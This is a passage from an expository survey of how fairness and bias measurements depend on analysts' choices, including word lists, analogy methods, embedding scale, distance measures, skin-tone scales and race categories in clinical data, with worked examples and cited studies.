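Controlling for name frequency could also remove some real prejudice, if people in prejudiced areas mention Black names less. But three of the original associations already had the wrong sign: areas with more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, which should not happen with a good measure of prejudice in the text. The coefficient for segregation fell only to −0.12, so the evidence that frequency explains the whole association is weaker there.

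This matters for the finding that European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are. Without outside data to check the score against, nobody can tell how much of it reflects attitudes and how much reflects the rarity of the names. An analyst can at least report how often each name appears and compare names of similar frequency.

### Where the lists come from

Analysts rarely explain their word lists. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, six borrowed from the social sciences, and others drew on crowd workers, dictionaries, official statistics or the text itself. Some lists included words that can create the association being measured. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees an association with women.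 One for unpleasantness included "cancer", which may appear more often with particular groups in some texts.

Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They took six published lists of female words and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words, in reviews of romances and in reviews of history and biography. The lists gave consistent results for romances but very different ones for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. Some of these differences are legitimate, because the lists don't all represent the same thing. One list consisted of pronouns and words like "woman", while another included "nanny", "baker" and "socialite", and a text may well treat women in general differently from nannies.

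Methods that look for a gender axis also depend on how the words are paired. With the ten standard gender pairs, one direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other. When Antoniak and Mimno kept the words but shuffled the pairs, so that "she" might be paired with "son", the dominant direction disappeared. But for words about social class, shuffled pairs gave a stronger common direction than deliberate opposites such as richest–poorest, which suggests that the deliberate pairs had not isolated class.

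Two lists can also be too similar for the axis built from them to measure anything. Lists of Black and white surnames taken from census data both contained "harris" and "robinson", and the resulting axis separated the two lists by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Analogies that cannot return the same word

The best-known evidence of bias in embeddings comes from analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". The usual method subtracts "man" from "computer programmer", adds "woman" and returns the word closest to the result. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that the standard code excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so it can never produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor".

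Lifting the ban changed the answer for "computer programmer" from "homemaker" to "computer programmer", and the answer for "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "doctor". It also cut accuracy on a standard set of analogies from 74 to 21 per cent, because the method now also returned "king" for "man is to king as woman is to". The unrestricted version therefore can't show that an embedding is free of bias either.

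Zhang and colleagues explain that the vectors for "man" and "woman" are so similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, that completing an analogy from one to the other usually just returns a neighbour of the word paired with "man". Asked to complete "man is to apple as woman is to", the embedding returned "apples". "Homemaker" was already fairly close to "computer programmer", with a similarity of 0.50.

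Bolukbasi and colleagues' second method searches for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to she–he. It needs less input from the analyst, but its results still depend on settings such as vocabulary size. Using Bolukbasi and colleagues' limit on how far apart the two words could be, Nissim and colleagues found that the female counterpart of "doctor" was "nurse" in a vocabulary of 25,000 words, "midwife" in one of 50,000 and "gynecologist" in one of 100,000. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used the 50,000 most common words, which excluded "gynecologist" because it ranks 51,839th.

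Analysts then choose what to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a study that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of prejudice against Black people. The researchers had entered the query backwards, and the embedding had in fact completed "caucasian is to criminal as black is to" with "police". They later corrected the error. A striking analogy is poor evidence of bias because anyone can find one by trying enough queries. Nissim and colleagues still accept that embeddings contain human biases, and projections and WEAT scores don't depend on analogies.

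### Do longer lists solve the problem?

A defender of bias scores can reply that no one should rely on a single pair. If each pair measures gender with some error, the average of many well-chosen pairs should be more accurate. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, provide the best evidence for this. They trained 32 embeddings from different random starting points for each combination of three bodies of text and two training methods, then measured bias with 23 gender pairs. For most words and pairs, scores were acceptably stable across starting points, although they were less stable for rare words.

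To find out whether the pairs agree with one another, they used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of whether the items in a questionnaire belong together. It was mostly at least 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency. That is good news for the average over all the pairs, but says less about any one of them. If the pairs' scores vary by similar amounts, then

α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

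where k is the number of pairs and r is the average correlation between two of them. With 23 pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only about 0.09. Alpha also ignores constant shifts. If one pair places every word further towards "male" than another does, alpha stays the same while many words change direction. Du and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues: a long list can rank words consistently even though its individual pairs often disagree about which side a word is on.

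Averaging over word pairs cannot remove an error that the pairs share. If the male word is the more common one in most pairs, adding more such pairs only makes the distortion more stable. Du and colleagues tested reliability but not validity.

Longer word lists also let researchers report uncertainty. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, repeatedly drew random samples from the gender words and neutral words behind the DirectBias score. The apparent difference between Reddit's politics and pictures forums was well within the variation from the choice of words (p > 0.5), but the programming forum remained clearly more biased than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Resampling can therefore show which comparisons survive a change of words, at least for words of the kind already on the list. The number of dimensions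 in the vectors affected the score even more than the choice of words did.

WEAT's own significance test is a poor substitute. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that such tests treat averages as individual observations, which hides how much single words vary. They obtained similar results from simulated data with no bias, and recommend a statistical model that keeps the uncertainty for each word.

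### Templates, layers and pooling in language models

Language models add further choices, because a word has a different vector in every sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts the seed and target words into bland templates such as "This is …" and applies WEAT to vectors for the whole sentences. Another version uses only the vector of the inserted word. CEAT uses thousands of real sentences from Reddit and combines the resulting effect sizes.

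In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) ran all three on the same models. These are some of their effect sizes for two of Caliskan and colleagues' tests, on the older BERT and the more recent OPT.

| Test and model | Template, whole sentence | Template, single word | Reddit, single word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male names with career words, BERT | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Male names with career words, OPT | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
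| European American names with pleasant words, BERT | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| European American names with pleasant words, OPT | −0.18 | −0.21 | 0.21 |

The career test's result keeps its direction but varies several-fold in size, and the race test's result on OPT changes direction between templates and Reddit sentences. Some earlier disagreements arose because the original SEAT code extracted the wrong vectors from a model called ELMo. Correcting this error changed the career result from −0.38 to 1.38.

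Replacing names with group terms such as "woman" also changed the scores, and neither was consistently better. Husse and Spitz prefer group terms for gender, because names also carry associations with ethnicity and age, but they found names more effective for race, which lacks good single-word terms. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven language models link stereotypical words to names. Stating the ethnic background of the names and the language varieties raised the bias scores by an estimated 0.36, and the scores of larger models approached the maximum of 1. This suggests that testing with names alone can understate what a model associates with a group, though the prompts with labels may also measure a different attitude.

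Analysts also have to choose a layer, since a model calculates a new vector for each word at each layer. Husse and Spitz combined all the layers of ELMo but used only the final layer of the other models, so their comparison of models is partly a comparison of layers. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) also applies SEAT to the final layer. Gender may matter more in earlier layers, since Klein and colleagues cite work on BERT in which debiasing had the strongest effect in layers 7 to 10.

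Pooling combines several vectors into one, for example when a model splits a long word into pieces. Husse and Spitz saw no effect on bias scores from using the first piece, the last piece or the average. But in the 2026 study of pleasantness in four newer models, using the last piece matched human ratings much better than using the first. Analysts therefore can't assume this choice is harmless in a model where nobody has tested it.

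Bland templates isolate the word of interest, but they may make bias look easier to detect than it is in ordinary text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines tests that look for a group marker in a model's internal vectors. The tests scored a perfect 1.0 on artificial pairs of texts that differ only in the marker, but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The paper offers this gap as one reason scores from vectors predict a model's behaviour in use so poorly.

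## Does a bias score survive a change in how distance is measured?

Stretching the axes of the space by different amounts can change the sign of a bias score, even when the seed words stay fixed. The employer stretched an axis in this way by moving from a ten-point to a 100-point test, but knew what the axis stood for and could argue about its scale. The axes of a word embedding are not labelled, and the usual training objectives do not determine their scale.

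### Stretching one axis

A skip-gram model's predictions depend only on the dot products of word vectors and context vectors. If a word vector is (1, 1) and a context vector is (0.5, 2), their dot product is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Doubling the second number in every word vector and halving the second number in every context vector changes these two vectors to (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), and their dot product is still 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The factors cancel for every word and every context, so the rescaled model makes the same predictions and fits the text equally well.

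Bias scores compare words with other words, and in these comparisons the factors don't cancel. Let x = (1, 0) represent "she" and y = (0, 1) represent "he".

| Change to all word vectors | w | x | y | cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both axes doubled | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Second axis doubled | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | −0.45 |
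| Second axis halved | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.45 |

The word w is neutral, male or female depending on the scale of one axis. Scaling the second axis by a positive factor k makes the association (1 − k) / √(1 + k²), which can take any value between −1 and 1. RIPA, the proposed replacement for WEAT, also depends on the scale. Doubling the second axis moves its score for w from 0 to −1.34.

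Word vectors can be altered in far more ways than one axis at a time. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the word and context vectors only through their products. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors, including one that tilts the axes towards each other, therefore leaves the fit intact if the context vectors undergo a compensating change. Only rotations, reflections and a uniform scaling of the whole space preserve all the cosines. With 300 dimensions, that leaves 45,149 independent ways to alter the cosines without changing the model's predictions. Such changes can give almost any three words whatever similarities one chooses, but they cannot do this for the whole vocabulary at once, because fixing the positions of 300 words usually determines the positions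 of all the others.

A definition of bias based on predictions, such as Ethayarajh and colleagues', avoids the problem because it depends on products of word and context vectors, which stretching doesn't change. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) similarly measures the distance between whole embeddings by the differences in their predicted probabilities that words occur together, so a stretched copy is at distance zero from the original.

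### When training fixes the scale

Designers often add a penalty to the training objective to keep the numbers in the vectors small, and the form of this penalty can settle the scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed two versions for simple linear models that recommend items such as films:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

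X is a table of which users chose which items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rows of XA are the user vectors, and the rows of B are the item vectors. The first version penalises only the product of A and B. Stretching an axis in A and shrinking it in B by the same factor doesn't change that product, so the scale of each axis is arbitrary.

The second version penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Suppose a user and an item both have a 1 on some axis, so their product is 1 and their squares add up to 2. Changing the numbers to 2 and 0.5 keeps the product at 1 but raises the sum of squares to 4.25. This increases the penalty, so training doesn't settle on those values. The result is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines.

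When the scale can be chosen freely, the cosines may make no sense. In a first-version model with as many dimensions as items, one permissible scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so no item resembles any other, yet the recommendations stay the same. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that even moderate rescalings greatly changed which items appeared similar.

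The second version has a unique scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether its cosines match meaning best. They cite experiments in which the first version predicted new data more accurately. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test this.

Word-embedding software does not seem to end up at a random scale. Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random changes of scale to GloVe vectors and compared the cosines with people's ratings of how similar words are. The original vectors matched the ratings better than most of the altered ones. Du and colleagues also found that bias scores are mostly stable across random starting points, which would be surprising if each run stopped at an arbitrary scale. But stability across runs of one procedure doesn't make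 its scale the right one. Carrington and colleagues raised word2vec's correlation with the ratings from 0.700 to 0.797 by stretching each axis to fit them, though part of that gain comes from tuning 300 scales on the same 353 word pairs they used for the test.

Analysts can remove this freedom by whitening the vectors, which means transforming them so that they spread equally in every direction. All stretched copies of an embedding then give the same cosines. If w, x and y are the only three words, the association of w after whitening is 0 in every row of the table above. On the 353 word pairs, a constraint of this kind improved GloVe's correlation with the ratings from 0.601 to 0.641 but reduced word2vec's from 0.700 to 0.645. On a second set of pairs, both correlations improved slightly. Whitening also makes the scale depend on which words are in the vocabulary, just as standardising the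 applicants' features made the weights depend on who had applied.

### Which scores can be compared in size?

Even if everyone agrees on the scale of the axes, a score of 0.15 can be large in one model and small in another. Schröder and colleagues require cosine-based scores to be comparable and trustworthy. A score is comparable if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the vectors of the words that define the groups. It is trustworthy if it indicates no bias exactly when every target word is equally similar to each group.

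WEAT's association score for a single word is trustworthy but not comparable. If a is the average of the female seed vectors after scaling each to length 1, and b is the same for the male ones, the score equals

cos(w, a − b) × ‖a − b‖

so no word can score higher than ‖a − b‖, the distance between the two averages. A model that places "she" and "he" close together has a low ceiling. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models, but two averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so at least the largest figure must come from a different calculation. The proof does not depend on these figures.

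By contrast, WEAT's effect size has the same limits in every model, but it can be zero when strong associations remain. Suppose the two target words in set P have associations of 0.30 and −0.10, and so do the two in set Q. The averages are equal, so the effect size is 0, although none of the four words is neutral. The effect size also stays the same if every target word moves the same distance towards "he".

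Stronger associations can lower WEAT's effect size. If both words in set P score 0.1 and both in set Q score −0.1, the effect size is 2. If the scores in P are 0.5 and 0.1 and those in Q are −0.1 and −0.5, the gap between the averages is three times as large, but the effect size falls to 1.66 because the scores are more spread out. Schröder and colleagues found this pattern in the language model DistilBERT, where one selection of job titles separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly than another but had a lower effect size. They consider WEAT suitable for confirming that a bias exists, but not for measuring its size.

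DirectBias, which measures overlap with a gender axis, gives comparable scores but can use the wrong axis. Suppose two female seed words lie at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male partners at (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups differ consistently only on the first axis, but the differences within pairs are larger on the second, so the principal component, which DirectBias uses as the gender axis, is the second axis. A word at (0, 1) is equally similar to both groups but gets the maximum score of 1, while a word at (1, 0) is closer to both male words than to either female one but scores 0. In BERT, two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the principal component, which had little in common with the direction of the other 23.

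Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, propose a score that meets both requirements. For one word and two groups, it is

SAME(w) = cos(w, a − b)

which is WEAT's association score divided by its ceiling. For a set of words, they average the absolute values, so that female and male leanings don't cancel out. They use the average difference between the groups instead of a principal component, which avoids the error in the last example.

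| Score | Same limits in every model? | Zero only if no word leans? |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, single word | no | yes |
| WEAT effect size | yes | no |
| DirectBias | yes | no |
| SAME | yes | yes |

Comparability in this sense concerns only the ends of the scale, so a word's score can still change when an axis is rescaled. In the first example, doubling the second axis moves the SAME score of w from 0 to −0.32, and halving it moves the score from 0 to 0.32. A researcher who uses SAME to compare two models still has to assume that their axes are suitably scaled.

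### Distance from an axis and distance from neighbours

An analyst can measure a word's gender by its position on a gender axis or by which words are near it, and the two methods can give very different results. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word2vec vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction, so that words such as "nurse" scored zero on that axis. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original scores, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups using only the altered vectors. The clusters matched the words' original gender for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before the removal.

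GN-GloVe is an embedding trained to concentrate gender information in a single coordinate, which users can then drop. In the same test, its match was 85.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary GloVe.

Removing one direction from an embedding barely changes most distances between words. Suppose two word vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.50, and each has a projection of 0.2 on the gender direction. Removing that direction subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from their dot product and slightly shortens both vectors, so their similarity falls only to 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

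A classifier can use the gender information that remains in the altered embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg trained one on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it correctly predicted the original gender of 4,000 others 89 per cent of the time in the altered word2vec vectors and 97 per cent of the time in GN-GloVe. In both embeddings, male names also still had a stronger WEAT association with career words than female names did.

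These figures come from the most strongly gendered words, so they overstate how well the method would work on an ordinary word. The clusters may also partly reflect subject matter. The female words included "breastfeeding" and "bra" and the male words "rookie" and "training camp", and an algorithm could separate sport from family life without any gender axis. This hardly matters for a system that screens job applicants, since a preference for sporting vocabulary could still favour men. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A score of zero on that axis is therefore poor evidence that a word has no gender association elsewhere in the space.

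### Learning a distance from judgments of comparability

Instead of altering the vectors, researchers can alter the rule for measuring between them. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, wanted to supply the distance that Dwork and colleagues' similarity rule needs. They use distances of the form

d(u, v) = (u − v)ᵀ Σ (u − v)

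where the matrix Σ sets how much each direction in the space counts. If Σ leaves every direction at full weight, d is the ordinary squared straight-line distance.

One method, FACE, starts with a group of items that should count as alike. It finds the main directions in which they differ and gives those directions no weight. The other, EXPLORE, starts with pairs that people have labelled comparable or incomparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is 2 / (1 + e^d), which is 1 when the distance d is zero and falls as d grows. It then looks for the Σ that makes the labels most probable.

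For word embeddings, Mukherjee and colleagues stipulated that all names are comparable instead of asking people for judgments, and used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City. EXPLORE also needed incomparable pairs, so they paired positive words with negative ones. They then ran WEAT on Caliskan and colleagues' word lists with the new distances in place of ordinary cosines. These are some of the effect sizes, which ignore direction.

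| Association tested | Ordinary cosine | EXPLORE | FACE, 50 directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasant words | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| European or African American names with pleasant words (first of three tests) | 1.36 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Male or female names with career words | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Science or arts with male words | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics or arts with male words | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
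| Young or old people's names with pleasant words | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

Of the seven associations that the researchers regard as unfair, each method made five statistically insignificant, while the association between flowers and pleasantness remained significant. But five of the seven tests compare groups of names, which will differ little under a distance designed to ignore differences between names. The science result is better evidence because that test uses words such as "she" and "he" instead of names, but the result of the very similar mathematics test hardly changed. The results also depended on the number of directions removed. FACE made the age association insignificant but not the career one when it removed three directions, and the reverse when it removed 50.

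Whether this removes bias or redefines it depends on who uses the distance. If a job site ranks applicants by the learned distance, two people who differ only in name will come out closer together, which changes how the site treats them. For a historian studying how newspapers wrote about African Americans, the new distance corrects nothing, because the associations are still in the text and the distance is just less sensitive to them. When the distance is used in Dwork and colleagues' rule, redefining similarity is the purpose. A low WEAT score then confirms that the distance follows the judgment that names are comparable, but it doesn't show that the judgment was right.

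The method can also discard differences that matter. FACE assumes that comparable items differ mainly in the protected attribute. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound on the error in Σ includes a term that doesn't shrink as items are added. This term is 1/9 if variation due to the attribute is ten times as large as all other variation. If variation due to the attribute is only twice as large, the term is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing because the true and estimated matrices can't differ by more than 1.

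A test on census data combined EXPLORE, a method for learning the distance, with a training method that enforces similar treatment. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, which takes recorded income as the proper standard. The typical gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.179 to 0.065, and balanced accuracy, which gives both income brackets equal weight, fell from 82.9 to 79.4 per cent. An earlier distance had already reduced the gap to 0.068 with the same training method, so using EXPLORE narrowed it only slightly more.

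### Uneven directions in language models

In some language models, a few directions account for much of the variance in the vectors, a property called anisotropy. In GPT-2, an older model, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for 41 per cent of the variance of the sentence vectors. Parupudi (2026) reports in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* that two random sentences in GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

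If w = (1, 0.5), with x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) as before, the association is 0.45. Adding a third coordinate of 10 to all three vectors raises both cosines above 0.99 and shrinks the association to about 0.005. WEAT's effect size can hide this shrinkage because it is divided by a standard deviation that also shrinks. Small variations in the dominant coordinate that are unrelated to gender can then outweigh the association. Word frequency is one possible source of such distortion. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines in BERT understate how similar people judge frequent words to be.

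Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures in 19 models, checking each against labels for which sentences have similar or related meanings. Some of the alternatives differ little from cosine. For vectors of length 1, for example, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so it ranks pairs exactly as cosine does. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, the best alternative improved the correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. In the nine models with unevenly spread vectors, it improved the correlation by 0.055, from a low starting point of 0.324. The best measures in those nine models compared the rank order of the coordinates or added up absolute differences, so that one huge coordinate could not dominate.

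Removing the ten strongest directions from the uneven models raised cosine's correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated most of the other measures' advantage, while removing ten random directions changed little. Removing the strongest directions from the well-spread models made results slightly worse, because those directions carried meaning. An analyst can't tell from how a model was trained whether its vectors are uneven or well spread. E5-Mistral had uneven vectors although its designers trained it for use with cosine, and multilingual BERT had well-spread ones without such training.

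Parupudi did not test bias scores, and agreement on sentence meaning does not guarantee agreement on gender or race. Unlike cosine, the alternative measures can change when an embedding is rotated, because rotation can change the rank order of a vector's coordinates and the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' coordinates. Training leaves the rotation of a static embedding arbitrary, so replacing cosine with one of these measures would make the bias score depend on another arbitrary result of training.

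In a 2026 bias study of pleasantness in four language models, Zhang and colleagues rejected cosine because of uneven directions in the embedding space. They wrote descriptions that combine twelve attributes, such as "white" or "black", and end in the word "person". They then measured how far changing one attribute moved the vector for "person" along a pleasantness direction taken from a trained classifier.

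A trained direction is less sensitive to stretching than a cosine is. If an axis doubles in length, the classifier can halve its weight on that axis and give the same result. This compensation is imperfect because the type of classifier Zhang and colleagues used also takes distances into account. The direction now depends on the 50 words used to train the classifier. To compare two groups, Zhang and colleagues divide the difference in average position by the standard deviation, as WEAT does, so their score can also be large when the underlying shift is small.

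## Does a disparity survive a change in how groups are categorised?

Regrouping the same people can make a disparity shrink, grow or appear, even if the classifier's decisions stay the same. An auditor who compares error rates by skin colour or race has to decide how many groups to use, where to draw the boundaries between them, and how to determine each person's group. The group label is a recorded feature like any other, so it can be a poor measure of what the auditor wants to know.

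### Skin colour on one scale or two

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made skin colour a common basis for audits of image software. They tested three commercial systems that classified faces as female or male, and grouped the faces by sex and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. An audit by sex alone would have averaged the errors for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and shown a smaller gap. Those systems are long out of date, but many researchers still use the method.

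Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to record how skin responds to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. The original scale had four types, all for white skin, and later versions added two for brown and darker skin. *Gender Shades* counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

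Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, argue that any scale from light to dark misses part of what makes skin colours differ. They use a standard colour space with three coordinates: L* runs from black at 0 to white at 100, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. They take L* as the skin tone and add a hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

For skin, the hue angle h* lies between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). Skin counts as light when lightness L* is above 60 and as yellow when h* is above 55°, thresholds that follow earlier work on skin measurement.

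Suppose two faces both have an L* of 65. If the first has a* = 15 and b* = 15, its hue angle is 45°, on the red side. If the second has a* = 10 and b* = 20, its hue angle is about 63°, on the yellow side. A scale based on L* alone treats the two faces as identical. An older formula, the individual typology angle, is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

and gives 45° for the first face and about 37° for the second, although they are equally light. It mixes yellowness into tone and ignores a* altogether, which its inventors acknowledged as a limitation.

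Thong and colleagues measured the skin in two widely used collections of face photographs, CelebAMask-HQ, with 30,000 images, and FFHQ, with 70,000.

| Apparent skin colour | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light, red | 46.95% | 52.82% |
| Light, yellow | 27.48% | 13.44% |
| Dark, red | 19.28% | 29.06% |
| Dark, yellow | 6.29% | 4.68% |

FFHQ looks more balanced than CelebAMask-HQ by skin tone alone, since about a third of its faces are dark, compared with a quarter in CelebAMask-HQ. But it is less balanced by hue, with 18 per cent of its faces on the yellow side, compared with 34 per cent in CelebAMask-HQ. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced much the same share of yellow-side faces, at 18 and 17 per cent.

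Thong and colleagues also found biases by both hue and tone in software that crops photographs and software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. When they changed the skin colour in images, classifiers tended to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine and people with redder skin as more likely to be smiling.

An audit by skin tone can miss a hue bias almost entirely. Suppose a system makes errors on 5 per cent of red-hued faces and 15 per cent of yellow-hued ones, regardless of tone. With the mix of tones and hues in CelebAMask-HQ, the error rate would be about 8.7 per cent for light faces and 7.5 per cent for dark ones. The auditor would report a small disparity against people with light skin and miss the ten-point gap between hues.

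These measurements describe the skin colour in the picture, which also depends on the lighting and the camera. They suit a test of software, because the software receives only the picture. They are less suitable for claims about how a system treats people of a given complexion, since warm light can move the same face across the 55° line. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) avoids this problem by using hue to measure how varied the skin colours in generated pictures are.

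### Ten tones and the people who assign them

Another response to the Fitzpatrick scale's weaknesses is to divide skin tone more finely. The Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk published in 2023, has ten tones and separates skin tone from racial labels. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, people with darker skin in particular find the Fitzpatrick categories less inclusive than the alternatives. The audit also cites a review of skin-tone labelling which found that many studies confuse tone with race or ignore disagreement between annotators.

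That disagreement can be considerable. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), an expert assigned Monk tones to photographs of 3,564 people, and other annotators checked a subset. They followed a ten-page protocol that required them to disregard race and lighting, but annotators chose exactly the same tone only 38.8 per cent of the time, though they were within one tone 88 per cent of the time. Two standard measures of agreement were above 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Such measures can be high despite few exact matches because, on an ordered scale, they count small differences as close to full agreement.

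When an auditor merges the tones into groups, a small disagreement between annotators can change a face's group. If tones 1 to 5 count as lighter and 6 to 10 as darker, a face that one annotator labels 5 and another labels 6 could go in either group. This would affect few faces in a sample of very light and very dark skin, but might affect many in a sample from the middle of the scale. A single expert labelled the whole dataset, so any tendency to see faces as lighter or darker than they are would affect every comparison made with it.

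Replacing annotators with a formula doesn't remove the uncertainty in skin-tone labels. For *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), researchers photographed 45 people under controlled light, calculated each person's average skin colour and assigned the Monk tone with the nearest reference colour. The results often differed from the tones people had chosen for themselves. The researchers attribute this to errors in human perception, but they also note that the scale's reference colours were defined under uncalibrated lighting. The calculated labels therefore depend on a distance measure and on ten uncertain reference colours. If an audit is about how other people treat someone, that person's perceived tone may be the better label.

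### Coarse and fine categories of race

American medical records often contain only broad categories of race, so patients from Indian and Chinese families are both recorded as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a Boston hospital where patients could choose either a broad category or a more specific one. The data cover about 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients, in four coarse groups and 26 finer ones.

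They tested scores that predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital, will soon die or need intensive care, or will return within 72 hours. For models trained on the hospital's data, they calculated four performance measures for each outcome, which gave 12 comparisons. In nine of them, performance varied more among the finer groups within a coarse group than among the four coarse groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian), in some cases more than twice as much. An audit that compared only the coarse groups would have missed most of this variation.

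The hospital's coding scheme places Brazilian patients in the White group, where they account for less than 1% of visits. They are admitted less often than White patients as a whole, and the model missed more of those who did need admission while raising fewer false alarms. The model performed significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for the White group on all three outcomes, but there are too few of them to change the group's average much. The scheme places Colombians and other South Americans under Hispanic/Latino, so an equally defensible scheme could have put Brazilians there too, which would have changed the figures for both the White and Hispanic/Latino groups.

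The finer groups differed in how their urgency scores related to risk, as well as in how often they needed care. A nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency score from 1 to 5. If nurses judged everyone by the same standard, a given score should imply the same risk of death or intensive care in every group. In three of the four coarse groups, this relationship varied significantly between the finer groups within them. Jacobs and Wallach describe this kind of measurement failure, and the coarse categories would have hidden it.

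The groups also depend on how patients fill in the form. Most Black patients chose only "Black", while others chose "Cape Verdean", "African" or "Caribbean". Those who gave specific answers had fewer other illnesses, perhaps because more of them were immigrants, who tend to be healthier on arrival. Movva and colleagues treat people who gave only the broad answer as a separate group. This is sensible, but that group is a product of the form. The study also covers a single hospital, so its results for any one group may not hold elsewhere.

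### When the groups become too small

Finer groups have fewer members, and small samples produce gaps by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10 per cent in every group, and an auditor tests it on 4,000 cases. With four groups of 1,000, the measured error rates of the best and worst groups will differ by about 2 percentage points on average. With 25 groups of 160, they will differ by about 9 points. The auditor would find a much larger disparity after dividing people more finely, although the true disparity is zero in both cases.

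To guard against this, Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random divisions of the data and applied a stricter standard of significance because they were making many comparisons. They also cut the coarse groups down to the average size of the finer ones, so that both were equally noisy. The variation within coarse groups was still the larger of the two in the same nine comparisons. The models were also not generally worse for smaller groups. For hospital admission and critical outcomes, none of the four performance measures was significantly related to group size.

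Some comparisons still rest on few cases. The data include 779 visits by Cuban patients. If 6 per cent of these led to death or intensive care, as in the data overall, there would be about 47 such cases. If the model's true miss rate for these cases were 20 per cent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. For critical outcomes, only the White category contained a finer group whose miss rate differed significantly from that of the category as a whole. The other categories may have contained no such differences, or the samples may have been too small to detect them.

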